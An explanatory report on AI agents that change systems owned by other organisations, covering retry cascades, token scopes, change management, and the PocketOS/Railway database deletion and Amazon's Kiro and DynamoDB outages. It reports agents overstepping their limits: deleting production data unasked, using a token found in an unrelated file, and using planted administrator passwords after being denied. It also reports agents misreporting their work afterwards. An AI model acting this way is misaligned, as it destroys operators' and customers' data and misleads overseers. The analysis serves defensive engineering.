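# AI agents that change systems owned by other organisations

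## Who controls what when an agent repairs a connected system

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task by taking actions through tools, such as running commands or calling another company's service. Companies use agents to find and fix faults in their software, much of which depends on services run by other organisations, such as card payments, hosting, databases and email. The software uses these services through APIs (application programming interfaces), which let one program send requests to another. When a fault is in one of these services, or appears to be, the agent is trying to repair a system that its own company does not own and cannot inspect.

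Dependence on other systems was a problem for engineers before AI agents existed. Treynor, Dahlin and colleagues (2017) wrote in *The Calculus of Service Availability*, "You're only as available as the sum of your dependencies." Ordinary programs have long retried failed requests and switched to backup services without human approval. An agent can also devise repairs that no programmer specified in advance.

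### A shop and its payment company

Suppose card payments start to fail at an online shop, and the shop asks its agent to get them working again. The shop's checkout sends each payment to the API of a separate payment company, which passes it on to the banks.

The shop is the operator, the person or organisation that runs the agent and gives it its task. The payment company is the system owner, because it runs the system the agent acts on. Downstream parties are those who depend on that system but had no say in the agent's action. Here they are the other shops that use the payment company, and their customers. These labels apply only to a particular repair. If the payment company uses its own agent to repair a failing link to a bank, the payment company is the operator and the bank is the system owner.

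A connected system can have many downstream parties. On 10 July 2019 the payment company Stripe was offline for almost two hours in total, and *Stripe Outage Smacked Businesses for Two Hours* (Verhage, 2019) reported that some companies could not accept orders during that time. Stripe's own engineers caused the second half of the outage while repairing the first, and no outsider or AI was involved in either half.

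### What the agent can see from outside

The shop's agent has the API's error codes, the payment company's public documentation and status page, and the shop's own logs. This is often enough to make the repair. If the shop released new checkout code at 17:50 and payments began to fail at 17:51, the agent can undo the release without needing anything from anyone else.

The agent cannot see the payment company's code, how loaded its servers are, whether other customers have the same trouble, or what the company's engineers are changing at that moment. Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2026) note in *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations*, a survey of AI in running online services, that with some kinds of cloud hosting the decisive evidence may stay inside the provider. "Reasoning cannot recover information that was never observed," they write, so an agent without that evidence has to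 take another measurement or report that what it has does not settle the question. A more capable model would presumably design better measurements, but each test request would still add load to a service that may already be overloaded.

Error messages can mislead as well. In October 2025, customers of Amazon's cloud division, AWS, got the error "insufficient capacity" when they tried to start new virtual servers. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, AWS had the machines, but an internal management program had lost contact with a database it relied on. Its records of which machines it controlled had lapsed, and AWS's software would not start anything on a machine without a current record. An agent that believed the message might have kept retrying until capacity became available. That is a reasonable response to a shortage, but the management program already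 had so much queued work that it could make no progress, and AWS's engineers had to reduce incoming requests before it could recover. Those reductions produced a second error, "request limit exceeded". An agent that got round that limit would have hindered the repair by adding requests the engineers were trying to keep out.

For nearly three hours at the start of the same outage, customers also could not open or view support cases.

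An error may also originate further back than it appears to. In September 2026, engineers at Uber described how hard it is to tell errors that a service generates from errors that it passes along. Uber runs those services itself, whereas a shop that gets an error from its payment company has much less information. The fault may well lie with a bank that the shop has never dealt with.

### How a correct repair does harm elsewhere

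Retrying is the simplest repair. Many faults last only a moment, so a payment that failed a second ago may well succeed now, and one extra request puts almost no burden on the payment company. Problems arise when several layers of software all retry at once.

Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures*, a chapter of the company's book on site reliability engineering (the discipline of keeping large online services running), works the sum. A user clicks a button. Code in the browser sends a request to a frontend server, the frontend calls a backend server, and the backend calls a database, which is overloaded and returns an error. Each of the three calling layers makes one attempt and up to three retries, so up to four attempts:

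- the browser sends the frontend up to 4 requests;
- for each of these the frontend sends the backend up to 4, which makes 4 × 4 = 16;
- for each of these the backend sends the database up to 4, which makes 4 × 4 × 4 = 64.

When three layers each make up to four attempts, one click can send 64 requests to a component that already could not handle its normal load. In general, *k* layers that each make up to *a* attempts can send *a*ᵏ requests to the component at the bottom. Traffic reaches this maximum only if every attempt fails, but in a serious outage nearly every attempt does. An agent that attempts the checkout up to four times adds a fourth layer and raises the maximum to 256.

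Retries can make even a small overload grow. In another of Google's examples, a backend that can handle 10,000 requests a second receives 10,100 and rejects 100. Those 100 come back a second later on top of the usual traffic, so the backend receives 10,200 and rejects 200, then 300, and so on until it may crash. Returning traffic to normal may not revive it, because too few servers are healthy enough to handle the load. Google describes a service that ran fine at 10,000 requests a second but began crashing at 11,000. With only a tenth of its servers healthy, traffic would have to fall to about 1,000 requests a second before the service could recover.

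Engineers have known for years to cap the number of retries, wait longer after each failure (exponential backoff), and add a random delay (jitter) so that clients do not all retry at once. *Retry Amplification in Distributed Systems* (2026) points out that without jitter, independent clients can synchronise and produce periodic surges. Uber's engineers go further and retry only at the point where the error arose. In their example, a chain of services in which every caller retries once sends eight times the normal traffic to a failing service three steps down. Limiting retries to 10% of traffic at each step reduces that to 1.33 times, and retrying only at the last step reduces it to 1.1 times. But Uber had to build shared infrastructure to work out where an error arose, and the shop's agent has no access to anything like that inside the payment company.

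Switching to a back-up provider leaves the failing service alone but can overload the back-up. *ContinuityBench* (2026) tested this kind of switch with AI models, sending traffic to Google's Gemini when the main provider failed. The paper describes a mechanism in which 100 simultaneous requests hit a back-up whose limit might be 15 a minute, and the rejected requests all wait exactly two seconds before returning at once. The paper's own routing system crashed and lost the back-up altogether. The rate limit presumably protected Google, but a smaller provider without one would have taken the whole surge.

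Retrying a payment can do harm even when nothing is overloaded. If a request times out, the shop does not know whether the charge went through, and a second attempt may bill the customer twice. The standard protection is an idempotency key, an identifier that the client attaches to a request so that the owner's system can recognise a repeat and carry it out only once. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) tested whether agents use such keys properly on four made-up software tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna reused the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions when the prompt called a second, useless key an "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when the prompt called it a "Candidate recovery key". Two sibling models, Sol and Terra, got all 40 right, so this is not a general failing of agents, though it is concerning that the name given to a useless key could decide whether a retry was safe.

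*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) reports substantially fewer duplicate actions when software makes the agent look up the state of the outside system before it retries. The test simulated two workflows and used hand-written checks. In practice, the agent can check only if the system's owner provides a way to look up what happened.

A single shop's agent is at worst a small nuisance to the system owner, but the owner has to handle everyone's agents together. Agents built on the same model and reading the same documentation may well choose the same repair in the same minute. GitHub (2026), which hosts code for much of the software industry, says that its traffic is growing rapidly, largely because of AI-assisted and agentic work, and that it is rebuilding its infrastructure to keep up. A burst of simultaneous repairs would add to that ordinary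 load.

### Tokens and scopes

An API has to establish who is calling, usually by checking a token, a string of characters that proves the caller has access. Each token has a scope, the set of actions and resources it allows. The shop's token might let its holder create charges and look up their status, but not issue refunds or change the bank account where the payment company sends the shop's takings.

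The API checks the token but not the reason for the call. If the shop's token covers refunds, the agent can refund every order of the past month, and the payment company's software will accept the requests as valid ones from a known customer. The token's scope therefore determines what the agent can do, which may be far more than the shop asked it to do and more than the payment company would have agreed to. The agent that deleted the production database (the live one that customers use) of the company PocketOS, on the hosting platform Railway, did so through a call that Railway's API accepted. An action's "blast radius" is everything it can damage if it goes wrong, and a narrow scope is the most direct way to keep it small.

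Zhao and colleagues make a similar distinction between capability and authority. They rank systems by the strongest action each takes without a new human decision, from scoring data up to carrying out reversible repairs that people approved in advance. Of the 22 systems they examined that are based on language models, 14 only advise, six investigate but cannot change anything, and two may make changes within narrow limits. These counts probably understate what companies allow in practice, because the survey covers published research and leaves out most general coding agents. A small shop is likely to have one of these coding agents, with a payment token in its settings.

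### How organisations change their own systems

Large organisations use change management, a set of rules for proposing, reviewing, scheduling, carrying out and reversing changes to their systems. Even their own engineers must follow these rules to alter a live system. A widely used version comes from NIST, the US standards institute, and FedRAMP's *Configuration Management (CM)* reproduces its text for companies that sell cloud services to US federal agencies. The details vary, but the steps are much the same everywhere, and nearly all of them are designed on the assumption that whoever makes the change works for the system's owner.

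Change control begins with a request that describes the change and gives a reason for it. Tarleton State University's *CM-3*, a short public example, also requires the owner of each system to set out how staff classify and prioritise changes. An agent can write a good request, but the shop's agent has nowhere to send one except a support form.

Many organisations then have a change advisory board approve or reject the proposal, according to the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 CM-3 Mappings*. NIST also calls for an analysis of the likely impact beforehand, and Open Security Architecture's version of NIST's guidance extends this to the effects on supply chain partners. The agent can work out what a change will do to the shop, but it has no list of who else relies on the payment company, and neither it nor the shop has the authority to approve the change.

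Reviewers also decide when the change may happen. Google advises making large updates outside peak hours or keeping spare capacity for them, and NIST has a control for blocking changes in circumstances that the organisation defines, which could be a holiday sales season. The payment company's engineers know about such a freeze and about any repair a colleague is halfway through. The shop's agent has neither piece of information and will act whenever the shop's payments fail.

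The change itself usually goes out in stages, first to a small share of machines and then more widely if nothing breaks. The shop can stage its own side, for instance by sending 1% of checkouts through the new code, but it can't stage a call that changes a setting for its whole account with the payment company. Staging can also miss faults when owners change their own systems. Google Cloud released a faulty feature region by region from 29 May 2025 without trouble, because nothing in the rollout triggered the broken code. On 12 June a policy change that did trigger it spread around the world within seconds, according to the company's incident report, which Willison (2025) quotes. The repair then caused a further overload, because the restarting systems lacked randomised backoff and overwhelmed the infrastructure beneath them. This took another two hours and 40 minutes to resolve, according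 to ITPro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature*. The best-known case of damage to other organisations is the security company CrowdStrike's faulty update of July 2024, which crashed computers at Delta Air Lines.

An outsider's agent is most likely to misjudge its work when monitoring the results. The payment company watches error rates across all its customers, while the agent watches only the shop's. If the agent's repair gets the shop's payments through by crowding out another customer's, every figure it has access to will show a success.

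Reversal means going back to the earlier version, and NIST requires organisations to keep old configurations for this purpose. But an earlier version may conflict with changes made since. Surfing Complexity's *Contributors, mitigators & risks* (2019) draws on Stripe's own account of its 2019 outage to describe such a case. Stripe's engineers restored service in under half an hour by restarting a group of databases. They then traced the fault to a recent database version and, that afternoon, returned to the previous one, which they knew to be stable. It conflicted with a more recent configuration change, and about half an hour later payments failed again. The symptoms looked the same as before, so the engineers at first repeated the earlier fix. They had full access to the code, the servers and the record of changes. An outside agent has no such record, and some of its actions, such as emailing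 every customer, have no earlier version to go back to.

People affected by a change should hear about it. FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026) requires a cloud company to notify its government customers of its initial plans for a major change 30 business days ahead, of its final plans 10 business days ahead, and again within 5 business days of finishing. Each notice must include the effect on customers and the name and title of whoever approved the change. Routine changes need no notice, and FedRAMP accepts that many of them run without human intervention, so automation alone is not a reason to object to the shop's agent. But the shop, unlike the payment company, has no list of the payment company's customers, so it cannot notify them of a change.

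A shop that cannot take payments on a Friday evening will not wait 30 business days. In an emergency, FedRAMP allows the system owner to act first, but the owner must still notify everyone and supply all the paperwork afterwards. Only the owner has this exception, yet an agent sent to fix failing payments is almost always working in an emergency. Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, expects that agents responding to emergencies will fix many incidents, but will eventually face one they cannot fix and make it worse before any human gets involved. People would then have to deal with the original fault, the agents' failed repairs, and possibly agents still attempting repairs. Hochstein is describing a company whose agents work on its own systems. If the agent belonged to another company, the payment company's engineers might not even know it was working on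 their system.

The last step is the postmortem, a written account of an incident, its causes and the changes made afterwards. It is meant to make the next incident less likely or shorter, not to assign blame. The template in GitLab's *2020-06-13* (2020) covers who was affected, how staff detected and diagnosed the problem, how they could have done each faster, and whether a fix already on the to-do list would have prevented it. AWS publishes postmortems after its largest failures and keeps them up for at least five years. After the October 2025 outage, it switched off the faulty automation worldwide until it could add protections. If an outsider's agent contributed to an incident, the agent's operator has the record of what it did and why, while the system owner has the record of what happened next. Neither can write a full postmortem without the other's record, and ordinary change management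 has no step that requires them to share.

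## The PocketOS database deletion on Railway

On Friday 24 April 2026, an AI coding agent working for PocketOS deleted the company's database through the API of Railway, the cloud hosting company where PocketOS kept it. PocketOS sells software that rental businesses, mostly car rental firms, use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. PocketOS was the operator, Railway was the system owner, and the downstream parties were the rental firms and the people who had booked cars from them. PocketOS and Railway each published an account within days, so readers can compare the two.

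### From Friday to Sunday

The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. According to PocketOS's founder, Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the agent was doing a routine task in staging, the copy of the system where PocketOS tests changes, when it ran into a credential mismatch. Without being asked to delete anything, it tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, which on Railway is the storage that holds a database's files.

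The agent needed a token to do this, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains with Railway's command-line tool. The agent used it to send Railway's API a single request, containing the instruction `volumeDelete` and the volume's ID. The API accepted the token and deleted the volume, which held the production database. Crane says this took nine seconds.

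Deleting the volume also deleted its backups. Within ten minutes, Crane alerted Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, in a public post on X, and Cooper replied that this "1000% shouldn't be possible". PocketOS restored from the newest backup it could recover, which was three months old.

On Saturday morning customers arrived to collect their cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from Stripe payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Some of the newest firms were still paying PocketOS through Stripe but no longer had accounts in the restored database.

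More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether it could recover the data. On Sunday Crane announced that Railway had recovered it. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, quotes Crane as saying that Cooper stepped in and got the data back within 30 minutes. Cooper gave ABC News the same figure, counted from when the two men got in touch. Neither man's account explains why the recovery came about two days after Crane's first message.

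Some reports misdate the incident. Crane's post calls 23 April the day before it, and the AI Incident Database's *PocketOS* page also gives the date as 24 April. But OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) lists it under 27 April. Leib calls Sunday "the day after the initial incident", which makes the recovery look a day faster than it was. The OECD entry also lists significant data loss, but Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reports that Railway restored the data, apparently in full.

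### Did a narrower token exist?

Crane wrote that customers could not limit a Railway token by operation, environment or resource, so every token was "effectively root", meaning that it could do anything. Railway disagreed. Its reply, by Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, lists four kinds of access:

| Access | What it reaches |
|---|---|
| Account token | Everything the user can reach, in every workspace |
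| Workspace token | One workspace, usually a team's |
| Project token | One project, or one environment within it, such as staging |
| OAuth | Whatever the user has agreed to share with an outside app |

PocketOS had an account token, the kind with the broadest access. Abdelwahab conceded that Railway's token page did not make clear which kind to pick, and that the easiest choice gave more access than the work required.

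Older documents support Railway and show that Crane was wrong to say tokens could not be restricted to one environment. In November 2025, Railway's *Use the Public API* described a token limited to one team and warned that a personal token gave access to all of the user's resources. A forum thread from roughly two years before the incident, *Railway CLI account-level API token support (for 1Password Shell Plugin)*, mentions project tokens.

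He was right about operations, though. Railway offered no token that could only manage domains. Before the incident, mariocodesforfun had asked on Railway's forum for a read-only token, in *API Token Read Only Access*, and learned that a token inherits the permissions of the user who creates it. A team could get a weaker token through the clumsy workaround of inviting a second user with a lesser role. In September 2026, Scytale, a company that connects to Railway to collect audit evidence, was still telling its customers that Railway tokens have no permission scopes. As of December 2026, Railway's *Public API* page still divides tokens by the resources they can reach.

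This weakens Railway's claim that the right scope existed. The token was for managing the domains of PocketOS's services, so it presumably needed access to production. A project token for production would have protected PocketOS's other projects, but it doesn't restrict which operations can be performed, so the agent could probably have deleted the same volume with it. A staging token would have prevented the deletion, but it couldn't have been used to manage live domains.

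### Did the backups survive?

Crane complained that Railway stored a volume's backups inside the volume, so deleting the volume also deleted its backups. Railway's documentation warned of this. About a year earlier, a customer called tlonny had worried in *Is there a way to protect PG backups (from volume wipe)* about accidentally wiping production and losing the backups too.

Abdelwahab replied that Railway also keeps "disaster backups" at another site, whether or not the customer has set up any backups. By this account, the ordinary backups only looked unavailable in the dashboard, because the deletion had cascaded to their records. Crane reasonably believed on Saturday that three months of bookings were gone, but on Sunday it turned out that the data had survived.

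But Crane did not know that the surviving copies existed, and could not reach them without Railway's staff. Railway's official advice has not changed much. In December 2026 its *Backups* page still listed "Wiping a volume deletes all backups" among its caveats. In its guide to Postgres backups, Railway advised customers in August to export separate copies of the database, because volume backups do not protect against deleting the volume. A customer would be unwise to rely on the disaster backups.

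*When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026) compares PocketOS with two earlier cases. In July 2025 an agent on the coding platform Replit deleted a customer's production database during a declared code freeze, and the platform's rollback feature restored it. In February 2026 an agent working for DataTalks.Club deleted a database on Amazon's cloud together with its automatic snapshots. The data was restored a day later from a snapshot that Amazon's support staff held internally. In all three cases the data survived somewhere the agent could not reach, which for PocketOS and DataTalks.Club was in the provider's hands.

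### Why the dashboard had an undo and the API did not

Railway had already built a way to undo a deletion. Abdelwahab, in *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway*, written before the incident, describes what happened when a customer deleted a volume in the dashboard:

1. The dashboard recorded the deletion as a staged change, which the customer could review before deploying it.
2. Railway's server checked that the user had access to the environment and was an administrator. If the user had set up two-factor authentication, the server required that too.
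3. The server scheduled the deletion for 48 hours later and emailed the administrators.
4. If anyone cancelled within the 48 hours, the server restored the volume. Otherwise it destroyed the data.

Engineers call this a soft delete. But the code in the post, though written to prevent accidents, deletes the volume immediately and irreversibly if a request doesn't ask for a delay, or arrives without a user or the ID of a staged change. A direct API call has no staged change, so this may be what happened to PocketOS. Cooper described the agent's route only as a "legacy endpoint" without the delay. A similar answer in sungkhum's forum thread, *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, was that deletions in the dashboard had a grace period but the API instruction that the agent called did not.

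The same code may also explain how a task in staging deleted production data. It gives a volume one ID across all environments but a separate "instance" in each. The request that Crane published named a volume but no environment, so if staging and production shared the ID, one call could have deleted both instances. This is an inference from the code, and Railway's account mentions only a production volume.

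Railway says the API had no delay because customers' scripts relied on it to carry out instructions immediately. That design is sensible if the danger is a person clicking the wrong button, which a script can't do. But an agent can choose the wrong action, as a person can, and then send it through the API built for scripts.

Within days, Railway changed the API so that volume deletions wait 48 hours, as they do in the dashboard, according to its *Changelog #0288*. Abdelwahab adds that backup deletions wait too. With this delay, the same request would probably still have taken PocketOS offline, but Crane, who noticed the loss within ten minutes, could have reversed it without Railway's help.

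The fix does not cover every way of destroying data. In May 2026, muckenhammer-create (2026) reported in *Production Data Loss* that they had accidentally replaced a production volume. They were told that a deleted volume can be recovered for 48 hours, but that there was "unfortunately no path forward" for a wiped one. Railway also promoted a feature for teams called Guardrails. By July, Railway's *Guardrails* page listed three policies, which restrict web domains, network connections and the sources of deployed code, but not deletion.

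Staging a change can prevent data loss even when the agent's judgement is poor. *The railway agent WIPED my production database volume!* (danniel-porto, 2026), also from May, describes a customer asking Railway's own agent why a database had crashed. The agent suggested that the volume might be corrupted and started replacing it with an empty one. The customer had no backup and believed that the data were gone. But Railway's agent can only stage a deletion for the user to review, and the customer's screenshots showed that the changes had been discarded before they took effect.

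### Which layer should have stopped it

Crane wanted destructive API calls to require a confirmation that an agent cannot complete alone, such as approval by text message or email. He also complained that the API did not require anyone to type "DELETE". A commenter on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, questioned this complaint: "It's an API. Where would you type DELETE to confirm?"

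The objection is a good one, because the caller of an API is a program, and an agent that has already decided to delete a volume will probably answer "yes" when asked if it is sure. If the API requires two calls, the agent can look up the second one and make it. Another commenter had built something more useful, an API that first returns a list of what it would delete, along with a one-time code, and deletes only when the caller sends the code back. With such an API, PocketOS's agent would have received a description of the volume before deleting it. That might have prevented the deletion, since the agent seems to have been mistaken about which volume it was, but nobody in the discussion reported testing the idea.

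Requiring a person to confirm by text message would stop the agent, but it would also stop every script that runs unattended at night. A commenter called jeremyccrane, apparently the founder, wrote that all destructive actions should require a human. Another commenter replied that Railway might as well remove those actions from the API, because nobody could automate them any more.

A delay avoids this problem because there is no confirmation prompt for an agent to answer. The API accepts the request immediately, so existing scripts keep working. The provider pays for two more days of storage, and somebody has to notice the deletion in time, but for deleting a volume a delay seems clearly better than a confirmation.

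Many of the commenters thought that the argument about APIs missed the point and that Crane was to blame. PocketOS had left an unrestricted token where an agent could read it and had no recent copy of its database outside Railway. Cooper similarly told ABC News that the customer's "rogue" AI had been granted a token with full permissions, although the agent had in fact found the token in a file. Crane replied that Railway's token page had no warning about what the token could do, and Railway has largely accepted this. His defence is weaker on backups, because Railway had explained what would happen to them in the documentation he quotes against it.

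*From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (2026), which analyses AI losses from an insurer's point of view, finds two places where no technical control enforced the ban on touching production. The agent could read a token with broad permissions, and one API call could delete both the data and the backups. PocketOS was responsible for where it kept the token, and Railway for where it kept the backups. Either company could have prevented most of the damage on its own.

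Kaya and colleagues tested what agents do with credentials they happen to find. They gave small open-weight models low-permission accounts on several kinds of database and planted an administrator's password in one of the application's tables. The agents used the password in only 24 of 4,032 trials, but in most trials they never saw it. Qwen3.5-9B used it in 20 of the 70 trials where it saw it, and Gemma-4-12B in 4 of 34, mostly after the database had denied one of their requests. These models are far weaker than Claude Opus 4.6, and the researchers added this analysis after seeing their first results. Still, the pattern resembles what happened at PocketOS, and it means that giving an agent a narrow token is of limited use if the agent can find a broader one.

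Coding tools can also have safeguards. Crane points out that Cursor advertised "Destructive Guardrails" in its documentation that could block commands affecting production, and that it published advice to have a human approve privileged operations. He also cites a December 2025 case in which a Cursor team member admitted a critical bug in Plan Mode, which is supposed to keep the agent from changing anything until the user approves. Several days after the PocketOS deletion, Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic.

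A tool that filters commands has to recognise the dangerous ones among everything an agent might write. Kaya and colleagues compared such a filter with restricted database accounts by running scripted mistakes, with no AI involved. The filter did as well as the restricted accounts in five of nine classes of mistake, better in three and worse in one. These results probably overstate how well the filter works, because the same team wrote the filter and the mistakes side by side. A restricted account that must be able to delete some rows can also delete the wrong ones. Recovery worked most reliably. On the four relational databases in the scripted tests, the minimum backups that the vendors recommend were enough to undo every loss of protected rows.

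Cooper has since argued for keeping repair agents away from the live system. In an interview for Latent Space's *Railway* (2026), he said that an agent run on production without a safe way to copy volumes is "going to nuke your production database", and that the only question is when. He would have the agent work on a copy of production and apply the change once it has been shown to work there. Railway sells tools for this, so he has a commercial interest in recommending it, but working on a copy would have protected PocketOS if the agent had no token for the original.

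### Written instructions and the "confession"

PocketOS had given the agent written safety rules, and Cursor adds rules of its own. Crane concludes that such text is "advisory, not enforcing" and cannot be the only protection. For example, the rule that the agent later quoted forbids destructive commands in git, the program developers use to track versions of their code, unless the user asks for them. Deleting a cloud volume is not a git command, so the rule does not explicitly forbid it. A careful engineer would see that the rule's purpose covers both, but the model has to work that out. A token without permission to delete volumes prevents the deletion however the model interprets the rule.

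Crane stresses that PocketOS was paying for the best model on the market, but newer models have made similar mistakes. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»*, reports that in July Claude Opus 5 confused a production environment with a test one and destroyed a database, which backups only partly restored. In September, Fadilpašić (2026), in *'I broke something'*, described an agent running in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, that deleted 48,000 files in less than two minutes. Agents also don't always stop when a user complains. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), a study of 20,574 coding sessions, includes one in which a change destroyed a developer's user data and the agent then prepared another that would have deleted the user accounts again. Individual cases like these don't establish whether newer models make such mistakes less often, but they do show that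 buying a better model is not enough to prevent them.

Even so, written instructions remain part of the standard advice. In August 2026, dimau posted *Recommended way to work with Railway through AI Agents* on Railway's forum, asking for a read-only token so that an agent could not delete production data. The accepted answer was that no such token exists. It recommended Railway's connector for AI tools, which lets the customer choose the projects an agent can reach, and custom instructions telling the agent to ask before doing anything destructive. PocketOS had relied on similar instructions in April.

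After the deletion, Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the database. In its reply, which Crane calls a confession, the agent said it had violated principles by guessing instead of checking, running a destructive command that nobody had asked for, and not reading Railway's documentation. Much of the press coverage repeated this as the explanation.

The model's reply is weak evidence about what caused the deletion. The model wrote it afterwards, from the text of the session and Crane's question, and models have at best limited access to the computation behind their earlier outputs. When the text contains a list of safety rules and the user has just pointed to a destroyed database, an apology that cites the rules is likely whether or not the rules influenced the original command. The admission of guessing follows the wording of an instruction never to guess, which the reply quotes in its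 first line. Futurism noted at the time that Crane's account relies heavily on the AI's self-diagnosis and so is not fully reliable.

Agents also get simpler facts wrong when they report on their own work. In the Replit case, according to Fortune (2025), the agent told the customer, Jason Lemkin, that a rollback would not work, but Lemkin then recovered the data. In trials by Kaya and colleagues, agents missed or denied the change in at least 4% of the reports they wrote after causing damage. In 17% of the damaging trials, the agent ran out of turns before reporting anything.

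Parts of the PocketOS reply can be checked. Cursor's record of the session would show whether the agent had opened Railway's documentation, and Railway's records would show whether staging and production shared a volume ID. Any reasoning the model wrote before sending the request would be better evidence of why it sent it than an apology written later. Crane's post reproduces the command and the apology, but not the steps the agent took between the credential error and the deletion.

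## Amazon's outages and the approval of automated changes

When Amazon's agents change Amazon's own systems, Amazon is both the operator and the system owner, and the outsiders are its customers. Amazon has the right to make such changes, but its customers cannot refuse them and afterwards know little beyond what the company publishes. Between October 2025 and March 2026, Amazon had a large outage that began in ordinary automation, a small one involving an AI agent, and a week of problems on its retail site during which an engineer followed bad advice from an AI tool.

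### Kiro deletes an environment

In mid-December 2025, engineers at AWS let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make changes to a live system. Four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and that the interruption lasted 13 hours. The newspaper's report, which GeekWire summarised when it came out in February 2026, also cited a senior AWS employee, who said the engineers had let the agent resolve an issue without human intervention and called the resulting outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

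The outage took down Cost Explorer, which shows AWS customers what they are spending. Amazon replied publicly that the disruption affected only this service, in one of AWS's 39 regions, and that no customer had contacted the company about it. The region was one of two in mainland China, according to CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*. Amazon blamed "user error", specifically misconfigured access controls, and denied that AI was the cause.

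Amazon also told reporters that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before it acts, but that the engineer was using a role (a set of permissions that a person or program takes on) that was broader than expected. Gizmodo's *Amazon Reportedly Pins the Blame for AI-Caused Outage on Humans* adds that Kiro's changes normally need approval from two people. Here, Amazon's systems reportedly treated Kiro as an extension of the engineer, so it had the engineer's permissions and did not need anyone's approval.

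Kiro's default prompt goes to the engineer who is already using Kiro and wants the fault fixed, whereas a two-person rule also requires someone else's approval. Amazon says it has since introduced "mandatory peer review for production access", which suggests that at least some engineers could previously change live systems without a colleague's agreement.

The Financial Times also reported a second, earlier incident involving Amazon's AI tools. Amazon called the claim that this incident had affected AWS "entirely false", but a spokesperson then told GeekWire that the incident had happened in another part of Amazon.

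### User error or agent error

The two accounts of the December outage are mostly compatible. Amazon does not deny in its reply that Kiro chose to delete the environment, and a role with too many permissions fits what the newspaper's sources described. Amazon attributes the outage to the role alone, but Kiro's choice was also necessary. The deletion would have failed with a narrower role, and the broad role would have done no harm that day if Kiro had chosen a different repair.

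Amazon's main argument is that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool, or by hand. The permissions would have let an engineer delete the live environment too, but most engineers would hesitate to fix a problem that way. A company that gives its staff broad permissions relies partly on that hesitation. Whether the agent's involvement mattered therefore depends on whether agents choose destructive repairs more often than people with the same access, and Amazon has published no figures on this.

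However, Eric Brandwine, a vice-president at Amazon Security, has described similar behaviour as a known problem. He told The Register that an agent asked to upgrade a database can become fixated on deleting and recreating it, without any malicious input (as related in Hembree, 2026, *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing*). This is very close to what Kiro reportedly did, which makes it hard to accept Amazon's description of the AI's involvement as a "coincidence" (quoted in Engadget, *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*).

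Brandwine's remedy was to explain in the agent's instructions why an action would cause an outage, which he said worked much better than forbidding it. Such explanations may well make bad choices rarer, but the agent that deleted PocketOS's database had also been given written safety rules.

Both sides have a stake in the dispute. Amazon sells Kiro to other companies and had set a goal that 80% of its own developers would use AI for coding every week. Gizmodo reported that some of its engineers would have preferred other companies' tools. The length of the outage is also unclear, because Amazon described it only as "brief".

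### How ordinary automation emptied an address record

No AI agent was involved in AWS's much larger outage of October 2025. It began with DynamoDB, a database service on which many other AWS services depend. To connect to DynamoDB, a program looks up the service's name in DNS, the internet's directory of addresses. DNS returns the addresses of load balancers, which spread requests over many servers. DynamoDB has hundreds of thousands of DNS records, which change whenever AWS adds capacity or a machine fails, so software maintains them.

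In its postmortem, AWS explains that this software has two parts. A "Planner" monitors the load balancers and regularly writes a new plan for which of them should receive traffic, and "Enactors" put the plans into effect. Three Enactors work independently in separate groups of data centres, so that updates continue if one fails. Before an Enactor starts on a plan, it checks once that the plan is newer than the last one applied.

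The failure was a race condition, a fault that appears only when separate processes happen to act in a particular order. The plan numbers here are invented, but the steps are AWS's:

1. Enactor A starts to apply plan 10. The plan passes the check because it is newer than the one in use. A then runs unusually slowly, because it has to keep retrying its updates.
2. The Planner goes on writing new plans, up to plan 30.
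3. Enactor B picks up plan 30 and quickly applies it to every DynamoDB address.
4. B starts its clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one it has just applied.
5. At the same moment, A reaches DynamoDB's main address for the region and overwrites plan 30 with plan 10. A made its check too long ago for it to prevent this.
6. B's clean-up deletes plan 10 for being too old. Plan 10 is now the live plan, so every address disappears from the record.

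From 11:48 pm Pacific time on 19 October, programs that looked up DynamoDB in Northern Virginia got an empty answer. Engineers had identified DNS as the source by 12:38 am. The deletion had left the records in a state that no Enactor could update, so the engineers had to restore them by hand, which they did by 2:25 am. Knock-on failures continued until 2:20 that afternoon, about fourteen and a half hours after the outage began. Engadget lists Alexa, Snapchat, Fortnite and Venmo among the services affected.

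AWS's automated health checks also made the aftermath worse. These checks test whether servers behind a load balancer are working, and take failing ones out of service. That morning they were testing new servers whose network settings had not fully arrived, so healthy servers failed one check and were removed, then passed the next and were put back. The extra work slowed the health checks, which triggered an automatic failover that removed more capacity. Engineers switched the failover off at 9:36 am. AWS said it would add a limit on how much capacity one load balancer can remove in this way. Such a limit works at any hour and does not depend on anyone's judgement during an incident.

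Having a person approve each DNS plan would probably not have prevented the outage, because both plans were valid when the Planner wrote them and deleting old plans is routine. The flaw was in the design: the software checked a plan's age at the start but not each time it changed an address. A design reviewer could have found this flaw, but only by imagining an Enactor so slow that its check went out of date.

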